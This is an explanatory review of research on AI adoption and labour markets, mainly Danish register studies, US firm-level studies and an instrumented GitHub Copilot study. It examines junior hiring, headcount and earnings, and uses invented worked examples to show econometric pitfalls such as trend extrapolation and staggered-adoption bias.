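In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to register data on everyone's monthly pay, hours and occupation up to that December.

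Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar workers who neither used them nor had an employer that encouraged it. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4% for other users. But pay records show the same gaps before ChatGPT existed. The gaps have not grown since, and the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. The same is true for daily users and for people who report saving over an hour a day. Without the earlier records, the survey would have seemed to show that chatbots raise pay by up to 9%.

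To study employment, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encourage chatbot use, about 43% of the total, with those that don't. Firms' age, size, productivity and similar characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so selection on characteristics recorded in the registers is weak. Total hours worked changed by the same amount in both groups, to within 2%.

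Humlum and Vestergaard find that jobs for early-career workers declined in several exposed Danish occupations too. These workers' share of employment, initially about 8%, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Workplaces that encouraged AI use showed no extra fall, and the estimates rule out one larger than about 0.33 points. An extra fall of that size at 43% of workplaces would lower the overall share by 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. Adoption could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the decline.

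This upper limit holds only if AI had no effect at the other workplaces. If employers everywhere stopped recruiting beginners because they expected AI to do the work, hiring would fall equally in both groups and the comparison would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes and the state of the economy as possible causes of the decline.

### Danish firms up to late 2025

Denmark's central bank reached a different result with the same wage register. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) identifies adopters from Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' IT use. Because the survey has included questions about AI every year since 2022, the researchers could identify firms that first reported using it in 2023. They compared these firms with others in the same industry that reported no AI use.

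Because adopters differ from other firms at the outset, the researchers compared each firm with its own earlier path. They fitted a straight line to the firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far the firm later departed from it:

gapᵢₜ = log(employmentᵢₜ) − (aᵢ + bᵢt)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the starting level and slope of firm i's line. The estimated effect is the average gap among adopters minus the average gap among non-adopters. It was −6% after two years and −11% by late 2025.

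The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, whose employment ended about 15% below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend, though they moved employment from more exposed to less exposed occupations. Adopters hired fewer people but did not lose more, and average wages did not respond. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a firm's use of AI and its staffing plans may both follow from a wider strategy.

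| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Workplaces that encourage chatbots, according to staff in late 2024 | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces that do not encourage chatbots | Firms in the same industry reporting no AI use |
| Sample | 7,000 workplaces with staff in 11 exposed occupations | About 4,000 firms, mostly with ten or more employees |
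| Last data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Effect on employment | None larger than 2% | −6% after two years, −11% by late 2025 |

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The end date explains part of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop in December 2024, when the central bank's estimate was about −6%, not −11%. That is still well outside Humlum and Vestergaard's 2% limit. Because the register is updated continuously, they could follow the same workplaces through 2025 to see whether a gap appeared later.

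The two groups of adopters had also used AI for different lengths of time. The central bank's adopters started in 2023, while a workplace in the other study might have begun encouraging chatbots only a month before the survey. In the comparison group, where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had still used one at work, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged their use. If the effect on employment were proportional to the share of staff who had used a chatbot, comparing these workplaces would show only 35% of the full effect. A full effect of −6% would appear as about −2%, which is close to the smallest effect Humlum and Vestergaard can detect.

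But they also looked at workplaces that offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot. There, 93% of workers had used a chatbot, so by the same reasoning we would expect a fall of about 3%. They detected no change, though estimates for such subgroups are less precise.

"Using AI" can also mean different things. A table in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) includes a study of French firms from 2018 to 2020 that estimated the effects of seven uses of AI separately. Employment rose with AI for computer security and fell slightly with AI for administrative work. A survey that asks firms about AI in general may combine such effects, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked only about chatbots. Statistics Denmark supported one study and ran the adoption survey for the other, so researchers may be able to apply both definitions to the firms that appear in both studies. If the results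 for those firms still differed under the same definition, something other than the definition would explain the difference.

The choice of unit has a less obvious effect. Humlum and Vestergaard drew their sample from people working in the 11 occupations in June 2024. A workplace that had closed by then, or had lost its last customer-service agent, could not enter the sample. The central bank identified its adopters earlier, so it could observe more of what happened to them afterwards. Researchers could check how much this matters by drawing a new sample of workplaces from the November 2022 register, though they would need another source to identify which ones had adopted AI.

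Firm size looks like a more promising explanation. If the central bank's average of −6% at the end of 2024 came entirely from small firms, and they had about three quarters of the weight, small adopters were about 8% below trend. In a sample that gave small firms only a quarter of the weight, the average would be −2%, which Humlum and Vestergaard might have missed. They could test this by estimating the effect separately for workplaces in firms with fewer than 100 staff.

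The central bank's results on firm size are not quite settled. In June 2026, the same researchers presented an earlier version in slides called *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). Their estimate after two years was then −8%, and they described a similar pattern when they gave larger firms more weight. That is hard to reconcile with the September finding that large adopters stayed on trend.

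### The risk in extending a firm's trend

Subtracting each firm's own trend could explain the disagreement even if AI had no effect on employment. Suppose an adopter added five employees a year during the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, reaching 100 at the start of 2023, and then added only one a year after the boom ended. A non-adopter of the same size added one a year throughout.

| Employees, start of year (invented) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
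|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter's extended trend | 100 | 110 | 115 |
| Adopter's actual employment | 100 | 102 | 103 |
| Adopter's shortfall | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Non-adopter's shortfall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This produces a gap that widens steadily and reaches about 10% after three years, much as in the Danish data, even though neither firm's employment depends on AI. The usual check on earlier trends would not reveal the problem. Bonin and colleagues report that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but a line fitted to a firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 will closely match those years whether or not it predicts 2025 well. The gap's concentration in small firms would not show whether AI caused it either, because growth at small firms is more erratic and a fast year is less likely to repeat.

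Some of the evidence is harder to explain in this way. Adopters' employment fell about 25% below trend in exposed occupations, compared with 7% in others. A general slowdown could account for the 7%, but it would produce the additional 18 points only if adopters had expanded exposed jobs unusually fast during the boom. In the June slides, Bonin and colleagues also gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size, hours and pay, which increased the estimated shortfall to about 14%. They did not list earlier growth among the matched characteristics.

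One direct test would be to compare adopters with non-adopters that grew equally fast in 2021 and 2022, since both groups should slow down by similar amounts after a boom. A second test would be to fit the same kind of trend to Humlum and Vestergaard's workplaces. If a 6% shortfall appeared there too, the trend adjustment would explain much of the disagreement.

Humlum and Vestergaard's adjustment for trends has the opposite weakness. Their 2% limit on earnings effects comes from a regression that subtracts a separate trend for adopters, fitted to the whole period, including the two years after ChatGPT's release. If AI gradually changed earnings, subtracting this trend would remove part of the effect. Their month-by-month estimates, which don't subtract the trend, still rule out an earnings effect above 3%. Both limits apply to individual users' pay, so they aren't direct evidence for or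 against a fall in hiring.

Non-adopters may also have hired more people because adopters hired fewer. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that the central bank found no clear effect on total employment, and that one of its governors, Signe Krogstrup, suggested that people whom adopters did not hire had found jobs elsewhere. If some of them joined non-adopters, part of the 11% is extra growth at those firms.

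### New tasks, new occupations and older staff

Work can change even when employment is stable. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI, 8% told Humlum and Vestergaard that it had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% where employers promoted it. Checking AI output and handling ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into the workplace made up another 26%. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had extra work, including 10% of the teachers in that group, mostly because they had to deal with their students' use of AI.

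The work of checking AI output and setting up the tools may help explain why time savings did not reduce hours. Of the users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks. A firm that still needs people to do this checking and setup has less reason to cut staff. That could change, however, because there may be less setup work once the tools are in place.

Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Between ChatGPT's release and December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users'. The effect was clearest for IT support staff, and there was none for teachers or accountants, who need years of formal training. This may be because chatbots supply knowledge that newcomers lack, or because people who have just started a new job turn to chatbots for help.

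Humlum and Vestergaard point out that chatbot users and non-users followed similar paths before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that users had always changed occupation more often. These similar paths don't show whether the chatbot or the new job came first, because the main survey recorded chatbot use in late 2024, after most of the moves. If people who changed occupation in 2023 and 2024 took up chatbots because they were new to their jobs, the data would show the same flat line followed by a rise. The researchers also ran a survey in late 2023, so they could check whether people who already used chatbots then were more likely to change occupation in 2024.

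The earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change occupation for better pay, so this difference is not an estimate of AI's effect. The relevant comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation.

The workforce grew older at the AI-adopting firms in the central bank's data, and the number of employees with less than two years' tenure fell about 24% below trend. If a firm stops recruiting for any reason, its staff will become older and longer-serving on average, so the ageing confirms that hiring fell but is little evidence of why. If hiring stays low, these firms will have fewer experienced workers to promote in ten years.

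### Junior jobs at firms that recruit AI specialists

Selection on growth matters less if researchers compare workers inside the same firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online profiles from Revelio Labs to follow about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. To identify these jobs, they searched advertisements for relevant keywords, then had a language model decide whether each match described such a role. By March 2025, 10,433 firms met the definition, making up less than 4% of the sample but about 16% of its employment.

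Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, six quarters later. Senior employment grew faster at adopters from 2015 onward. As in the Danish central bank's study, junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Fewer juniors left, and slightly more were promoted.

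Hosseini and Lichtinger also estimated a triple difference between juniors and seniors, with firm-by-quarter effects that work like the firm-by-month effects in the ADP study. They also controlled for changes that affected juniors throughout an industry. The estimate was again about −9%. It could still be wrong if firms that recruit AI specialists had other reasons to favour experienced staff, such as a plan to do more technical work.

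The early start of the decline is puzzling because a firm counts as an adopter from the beginning even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. Some of the fall in 2023 may therefore have come before firms adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, though they can't test this with their data. They also ran an event study around each firm's first integrator advertisement. Junior employment showed no significant difference in the two years before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This timing fits an effect of adoption better than an effect of expectations.

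Advertisements for specialists measure something different from workers' survey answers about chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements capture ordinary chatbot use, which requires no specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their definition misses firms whose staff start using AI without one, and argue that this makes their estimate too small. But a firm that hires someone to redesign its work may be planning a reorganisation that most firms using AI are not. The 9% estimate may therefore be accurate for such firms but too large for others, and the Danish null result could also hold for chatbots.

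### How staggered adoption misleads a standard regression

An event study around each firm's adoption date has to account for firms adopting at different times. Suppose three firms would each employ 100 people every year without AI. Each employs 2 fewer people in the year it adopts AI, 6 fewer in the second year and 12 fewer in the third.

| Employees (invented) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
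| Firm A, adopts in 2023 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 88 |
| Firm B, adopts in 2024 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Firm C, adopts in 2025 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The table has six cases of a firm using AI for a year, with an average loss of 5 jobs. Suppose a researcher fits the standard fixed-effects regression to the table's twelve numbers, with an indicator that equals 1 from the year a firm adopts AI. The estimated effect, β, is +0.6, so the researcher would conclude that adoption slightly increases employment, although every firm lost jobs in every year it used AI.

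The coefficient β is a weighted sum of the six effects, with weights that depend only on when the firms adopted:

β = 0.5(−2) + 0.1(−6) − 0.3(−12) + 0.4(−2) + 0(−6) + 0.3(−2) = +0.6

The first three terms are firm A's effects in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the next two are firm B's, and the last is firm C's. Firm A's loss of 12 jobs in 2025 has a weight of −0.3, so it raises the estimate by 3.6. The weight is negative because all three firms use AI by 2025, so the regression partly uses firm A as a control for firm C, which is known as a "forbidden" comparison.

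If AI's effect were the same in every year after adoption, the negative weight would not distort β. With a constant loss of 5 jobs, all six effects would be −5, and β would also be −5 because the weights add up to 1. The negative weight becomes a problem when effects grow, as they would if firms reduced their staff gradually by hiring less.

In one of the newer estimators that avoid such comparisons, which Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021, researchers estimate a separate effect for each group of firms g that adopted at the same time, at each later date t:

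effect(g, t) = change since the period before adoption in group g − change over the same period in firms that have not adopted by t

Comparing firm A with B and C in 2023 gives an effect of −2 − 0 = −2. In 2024 only C has yet to adopt, so the effects are −6 for A and −2 for B. All three estimates are correct. Researchers can then average them using non-negative weights they choose. The simple average is −3.3.

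That average is smaller than the true figure of −5 because it leaves out 2025, when no firm without AI remains for comparison. The regression estimated that year's effects only by making invalid comparisons. Firms without AI are becoming scarce in real data too. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), 59% of Danish firms now use AI. Bonin and colleagues argue that firms still without it in 2025 were no longer a credible comparison group for new adopters. They avoid staggered adoption dates by studying only the firms that adopted in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard avoid them by measuring everyone's changes from November 2022, but this includes months before many of their adopters had started using AI.

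None of these methods removes selection bias. If firm A adopted AI in the same month that it won a large contract, a researcher comparing it with firms B and C would attribute the growth from the contract to AI, however carefully they weighted B and C.

### Headcount growth among Ramp's customers

Kharazian and colleagues applied Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to 21,559 US firms. They combined payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company, with staff numbers from Revelio Labs. A firm became an adopter in the first of three consecutive months in which it paid AI suppliers at least $100. The researchers compared adopters with firms that adopted later, because adopters had already been growing faster than firms that never adopted.

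One study divided 5,633 adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee in the first three months. The third that spent most, about $34 a month per employee on average, had 10.2% more staff on average over the following two years than comparable firms that had not yet adopted. Entry-level staff rose by 12.0%. Staff numbers at the other adopters, which spent about $3 per employee, changed by −0.6%, with a 95% range of roughly −4% to +3%.

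The heavy spenders were small, averaging 27 employees, compared with 193 at the other adopters. Given the number of firms in each group, the heavy spenders employed only about 5% of the adopters' combined staff. When the researchers analysed sectors separately, growth among heavy spenders was significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

Some evidence suggests that these firms were expanding for other reasons. The estimated gain keeps rising, to 32% after 18 months and 57% after 24, though few firms have been in the data that long. This looks more like start-up growth than the effect of a few software subscriptions. Venture capital funds had backed 34% of adopters but only 9.5% of firms that never adopted. A start-up that raises money can buy AI tools and recruit staff in the same month, and comparing it with firms that raise money later would make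 the growth look like an effect of AI. Ramp could test this by comparing firms that received funding in the same quarter.

The estimates before adoption give some grounds for this concern. For heavy spenders' total headcount, 3 of the 11 monthly estimates differed significantly from zero, whereas typically about one in twenty would by chance.

The measure of heavy spending may also select firms that are about to grow. It divides AI spending in the first three months by the number of staff before adoption. If a firm with 10 employees pays $30 a month for each person and quickly hires 5 more, its monthly spending rises from $300 to $450, or from $30 to $45 per original employee. Firms that hire quickly are therefore more likely to be in the top third. Kharazian and colleagues stress that using headcount from before adoption keeps later hiring out of the denominator, but later hiring still increases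 the numerator. Ranking firms by spending in the first month alone would reduce this problem.

Ramp, which employs two of the three researchers, has a commercial interest in the result because it sells companies a platform for managing their spending, including on AI. The paper advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. Ramp announced the study under the title *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, although about 70% of the adopters showed no significant change. The researchers do report the pre-trends and the uneven results openly.

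Headcount also leaves out freelancers. Kharazian and colleagues describe an earlier study by Stevens, *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), of firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT. For every dollar these firms cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. A firm could therefore add employees while paying for less human work in total.

The Ramp study finds that entry-level employment rose by 12%, while Hosseini and Lichtinger find that junior employment fell by about 9%, even though both count staff from Revelio's profiles. Much of this gap may arise because the studies cover different kinds of adopter. Among Ramp's lighter spenders, which were larger firms on average, entry-level workers' share of staff fell by 0.5 percentage points, also a decline but far smaller than Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Firm size alone cannot explain all the differences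 between studies, because small adopters shrank relative to trend in Denmark but grew in the US. Applying both definitions of adoption to the same Revelio firms would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

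## Using adoption dates that firms did not choose

Selection into adoption would matter less if some firms had adopted AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, identified large companies' purchasing calendars as a possible source of such differences. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and explains code, at 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025. The firms employ 45 million people, including 38% of the US programming workforce. All of them already kept their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, when the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. By mid-2025, 62% had bought it.

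### Ordinary comparisons in the same firms

Raymond and Dillon first made the same kind of comparison as other researchers. They linked GitHub's licence records to Revelio's online profiles and counted hires and employees in technical jobs, such as software and cybersecurity engineering. The table gives the results in log points.

| Comparison | Technical hires | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
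| Before and after each firm adopted Copilot | −5.1 | +1.8 |
| Adopters and non-adopters, before and after November 2022 | −10.1 | +6.7 |

Copilot appears to reduce demand for technical staff when demand is measured by hires, but to increase it when measured by headcount. Event studies show pre-trends in both outcomes. The firms that later adopted Copilot had hired unusually heavily in 2021 and slowed their hiring throughout 2022, before they could buy it.

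A hiring boom followed by a slowdown can produce both results even if AI has no effect. Suppose a firm has 800 technical employees at the start of 2021 and loses 40 a quarter. It hires 70 a quarter in 2021, 55 in 2022 and 45 in 2023. Hiring in 2023 is 28% below the average of the previous two years, yet headcount reaches its highest level, 1,000, by the end of the year.

Monthly technical hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

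### Contract reviews as an instrument

Developers at a large company usually can't install new software themselves. Legal, security and purchasing staff have to vet the supplier and agree a price, and getting them together for a single product takes time. GitHub's business customers already bring these staff together for regular contract reviews, typically once a year. Even before Copilot existed, the share of firms adding ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

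Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's records as of December 2022 to find the date of each firm's first review after Copilot's launch. This date was their instrument, a variable that shifts adoption but affects the outcome only through adoption. A firm with a review in February 2023 had a convenient opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November, and neither had chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

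Using an instrument takes two estimates, and the first stage is the effect of the instrument on adoption. Compared with firms still waiting for their review, reviewed firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot after six months and 19.3 points more likely after twelve. The reduced form is the effect of the instrument on the outcome across all firms, whether or not they adopted. Technical hiring at reviewed firms began to fall after about five months and was 7.6% lower after a year.

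### From 55 hires to 51 and 39

After a year, only about a fifth of reviewed firms had Copilot because of their review. Some of the others would have bought it by then anyway, and the rest still hadn't. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt, the whole average decline must come from the fifth whose adoption it changed. These firms are the compliers. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the effect on them, which is called the Wald ratio:

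effect on compliers = effect of reviews on hiring ÷ effect of reviews on adoption

In the quarterly data that Raymond and Dillon use for their main result, the effect on hiring after four quarters is −0.073 in logarithms and the effect on adoption is 0.215. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.340, which is a 29% fall in hiring (e^−0.340 = 0.71).

Before Copilot's launch, the average firm made about 55 technical hires a quarter. The reduced-form estimate implies an average of 51 across reviewed firms, and the Wald ratio implies 39 among compliers. As a rough check without logarithms, dividing the average loss of 4 hires by 0.215 gives a loss of nearly 19 hires per complier. The figure of 39 assumes that compliers also started from 55. Researchers can't check this because identifying the compliers would require knowing which adopters would have waited without a review.

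By coincidence, technical hiring in the whole sample also fell from 55 a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. This second decline reflects every cause, including interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounts for 19% of it if only compliers reduced their hiring, and 51% if all adopters responded as the compliers did. The 51% figure is much more speculative, because firms keen enough to buy Copilot without waiting for a review may have responded quite differently.

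The 29% estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% range runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, which includes zero. It also includes the 5% fall from the ordinary comparison, so we can't conclude from the instrument that the ordinary estimate was too small. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring to some extent is stronger, since the monthly estimate of 7.6% is statistically significant, although the quarterly version is not.

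### Fewer junior programmers

The results are clearer for particular jobs. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to rate how much of each technical job consisted of writing, testing and explaining code, based on descriptions of jobs that began between 2018 and 2022. Coding averaged 47% of the job for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 5% for design engineers. They compared the four roles with the most coding to the four with the least. The table shows the change in hiring at reviewed firms after four quarters, calculated from the published coefficients.

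| | Four roles with most coding | Four roles with least coding |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −10% | +8% |
| Experienced | 0% | −5% |

Junior hiring in the roles that involve the most coding fell by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other roles, with a 95% range from 7% to 25%. This is much firmer evidence than the estimate for total hiring. A bad year at the firm is also a less likely explanation for this result, because it should have reduced hiring in all four groups.

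Among compliers, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% (range −72% to +1%). Raymond and Dillon describe hiring of experienced software engineers as unaffected, but the range is −56% to +64%, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

They also estimate that Copilot reduced the share of junior technical recruits who start in the most coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. Part of that drop comes from an implied rise of about 40% in compliers' junior hiring for the other roles. Without that rise, the share would have fallen only to about 61%.

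A simple identity helps to show why junior and senior hiring might diverge:

workers needed in a group = the group's share of software tasks × the firm's total tasks ÷ tasks completed per worker

Suppose Copilot leads a firm to take on 20% more software work and lets everyone complete 25% more tasks. The firm then needs 4% fewer juniors and 4% fewer seniors, because 1.2 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96. If senior engineers also start using Copilot for work they used to delegate, and the juniors' share of tasks falls from 40% to 30%, the firm needs 28% fewer juniors and 12% more seniors. A change in total software work affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the divergence. Experiments have found that such tools speed up novices the most, but employers may still prefer to give the tool and the work to someone more experienced.

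The experienced software engineers hired by reviewed firms were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree and had finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier on average. These figures come from incomplete profiles. In the same data, the degree year is missing for about half of the jobs in 2021 and 2022.

### Departures, headcount and vacancies

Technical separations did not change significantly. Across reviewed firms, the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12% after a year. But the review did not lead most of those firms to adopt Copilot. For compliers, the firms that adopted it because of the review, the range is much wider, from a fall of 28% to a rise of 89%. The study therefore found no sign of layoffs, but it could easily have missed them among compliers.

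Technical headcount was 1.6% lower at reviewed firms, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Even a large fall in hiring shrinks an established workforce only slightly within a year. Reviewed firms had about 14% fewer open technical vacancies, though this too could be due to chance, and vacancies stayed open about as long as before. They would probably have stayed open longer if firms had wanted just as many recruits but struggled to find people with AI skills.

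Raymond and Dillon also looked for a shift of technical work to India, where many of the firms have engineers. They found none, but the estimate for hiring in India is too imprecise to rule out a substantial change.

### Do the review dates meet the requirements?

An instrument that barely affects adoption is unreliable, because a small error in the first stage changes the ratio a lot. Econometricians measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, which here is the squared ratio of the first-stage estimate to its standard error. Its value is 30.7, above a common threshold of 23.1.

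Firms might have anticipated a review by buying Copilot early or by putting off the purchase until the review. Either would have changed the monthly adoption rate as the review approached. Among firms that did not yet have Copilot, about 4% bought it each month before the review, and the share jumped only in the month of the review. This is good evidence against anticipation.

It is harder to establish that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. A company might hold its reviews when it sets annual budgets, for example, or a manager counting GitHub licences might decide that the company has too many programmers. The Wald ratio magnifies any resulting bias because it divides by 0.215. If reviews directly lowered hiring by 1%, the estimated fall among compliers would be almost 5 percentage points too large.

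To test whether reviews directly affect technical hiring, Raymond and Dillon moved every review date back by a year, to a time when companies could not yet buy the business version of Copilot. These placebo reviews had no significant effect. However, the estimate two quarters after a placebo review was −3.3 log points, compared with −5.0 two quarters after a real one, and the placebo estimate's 95% range, about −9 to +2, includes the real estimate. Two of the estimates for the quarters before the placebo date also differed significantly from zero, though the pre-placebo estimates were not jointly significant.

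The placebo test has to stop after two quarters because later quarters would overlap with Copilot's launch, but the real decline became clear only in the third and fourth quarters. If the −3.3 log points were a true effect of reviews and lasted for a year, the estimate for compliers would become (−0.073 + 0.033) ÷ 0.215 = −0.186, a fall of 17% instead of 29%.

A comparison with other occupations is more convincing. A company-wide hiring freeze would probably have reduced hiring of accountants, but their hiring did not fall after a review. A cut to the IT budget would probably have reduced hiring of cybersecurity and infrastructure engineers as well as programmers, but hiring in the four roles with the least coding did not fall either. Any explanation that doesn't involve Copilot would need to include a reason why contract reviews reduce hiring of junior programmers in particular.

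### Larger firms and a shrinking comparison group

Review dates are not completely random. GitHub's sales staff earned more commission on bigger contracts, so they approached the largest customers early in the calendar year, and later reviews fell at about the same time of year as the original signing. Firms with reviews in the first half of 2023 were therefore 0.24 standard deviations larger in log headcount than the rest, but they had similar earlier hiring rates, industries and shares of junior staff.

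If large firms cut hiring more than small ones after 2022 for some other reason, early reviews would appear to reduce hiring. Raymond and Dillon checked for this by letting hiring follow a separate path in each of three firm-size groups. The reduced-form estimate changed only from −7.3 to −7.7 log points. Allowing separate paths by industry made just as little difference.

These checks do not address which firms remain for comparison after a year. The average gap between reviews is 12 months, so most firms had been through one by early 2024. From then on, the only comparison firms are those whose first review after the launch came in 2024 or later. These firms are probably few, and may have unusual contracts. The published comparison of characteristics is between firms reviewed in the first half of 2023 and all the others, so it does not show whether this late group is similar. The standard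 error of the hiring estimate more than doubles between the first and fourth quarters after a review, which is consistent with having fewer comparison firms. A separate table of the late group's size, industry and earlier growth would be useful.

The Wald ratio also assumes that the effect of Copilot does not depend on how long a firm has had it. Suppose hiring falls by 5% after six months with Copilot and by 10% after a year. Of 100 firms, 20 adopt Copilot because of a review and would otherwise not have it a year later. Another 20 adopt it six months earlier than they would have without the review. After a year, the review has lowered hiring by 10% at the first 20 firms and by 5% at the second 20, an average of 3% across all 100. The first stage counts only the first 20, so the ratio is 3% ÷ 0.2 = 15%, although the true effect after a year is 10%. Raymond and Dillon state this assumption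 and acknowledge that their estimates can't distinguish a constant effect from a growing one.

### Microsoft's part in the study

Microsoft sells Copilot, and Dillon works at Microsoft Research. Raymond, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received a Microsoft Research fellowship. It isn't obvious which result would suit Microsoft best, because customers might like to hear that Copilot lets them recruit fewer programmers, while politicians might prefer to hear that it causes no layoffs. The more practical concern is that other researchers would need GitHub's cooperation to repeat the analysis, because GitHub holds the licence and review records.

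The study also covers large, established companies during a period when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions. Programming agents that carry out whole tasks could have larger effects, and smaller firms could respond by expanding. Because software companies sell new products through the same recurring reviews, researchers with access to the review dates could use this method to study newer tools.

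### Adoption by the parent company

In a multinational, managers at headquarters may decide whether a branch abroad uses AI. If a head office in Chicago introduces AI throughout the company, its Warsaw branch may adopt it regardless of what local managers had planned. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used this link between headquarters and foreign affiliates in an instrumented event study covering 41 countries. They had 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records, and inferred adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI. *AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* (2026), a set of slides, uses Bosch's introduction of AI systems as an example.

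Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that affiliates of adopting companies reduced the junior share of their workforce relative to comparable affiliates. The share fell mainly because senior employment grew, and overall employment showed signs of modest growth. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment at adopting companies rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%. The article does not specify whether these figures come from the instrumented comparison.

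Together, the two figures mean that junior employment fell by about 9% relative to senior employment (1 − 0.97 ÷ 1.067). About two thirds of this gap comes from senior growth. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of juniors and seniors in the US also gave a fall of about 9%. A falling junior share in a US firm or a foreign affiliate may therefore mean fewer junior jobs, more senior jobs, or both.

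The instrument deals with local reasons for adopting AI better than with company-wide ones. Suppose the Chicago head office has a successful year, introduces AI and expands its management everywhere. Senior employment in Warsaw would grow even if nobody there used the new tools, and comparing the branch with other Polish employers would not remove this effect. This is more of a concern because Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment at US adopters had been growing faster since 2015, long before generative AI. One could test for this by comparing branches of the same parent, since a company-wide expansion should also appear in branches whose work AI can barely help with, such as warehouses.

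Business Standard also reports that junior losses were somewhat deeper in richer and more digitised economies. That would make sense if AI were the cause, since workers there can use it for more of their tasks. But companies may have other reasons to change their operations in those countries first.

### Adoption by similar American firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the US. It matches each European firm with similar American firms and uses the American firms' rate of AI adoption as an instrument for the European firm's own. A German toolmaker's staffing problems, for instance, should not affect whether toolmakers in Ohio buy AI.

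The paper's estimates imply that AI raised output per worker by 4% in the short run, while wages rose and employment did not fall. Medium and large firms gained the most. The increase in output per worker came from capital deepening, meaning that firms had more equipment, software or other capital for each worker.

This method can mislead because European and American firms in the same industry share more than their suitability for AI. Suppose 30% of American toolmakers use AI, compared with 10% of American furniture makers, and the corresponding gap in Europe is 10 points. If output per worker is 0.4% higher at European toolmakers than at comparable furniture makers, the Wald ratio is 0.4% ÷ 0.1 = 4%. But if half of that 0.4% came from a worldwide rise in orders for machine tools, the true effect of AI would be only 2%. Capital deepening makes this a reasonable worry, because an industry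 boom also leads firms to invest.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, and that the relationship is about equally strong in Europe and the US. This pattern would appear if AI raised productivity in both places, but also if some industries were modernising faster everywhere, which would undermine the instrument. Bick and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause. Henseke's instrument, which relied on adoption elsewhere in the same country, had a similar weakness.

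Employment did not fall at European firms, but that does not contradict the finding that Copilot reduced hiring of junior programmers. Junior programmers make up a small part of most workforces, and even technical headcount did not change significantly in the Copilot study.

### Bans and outages

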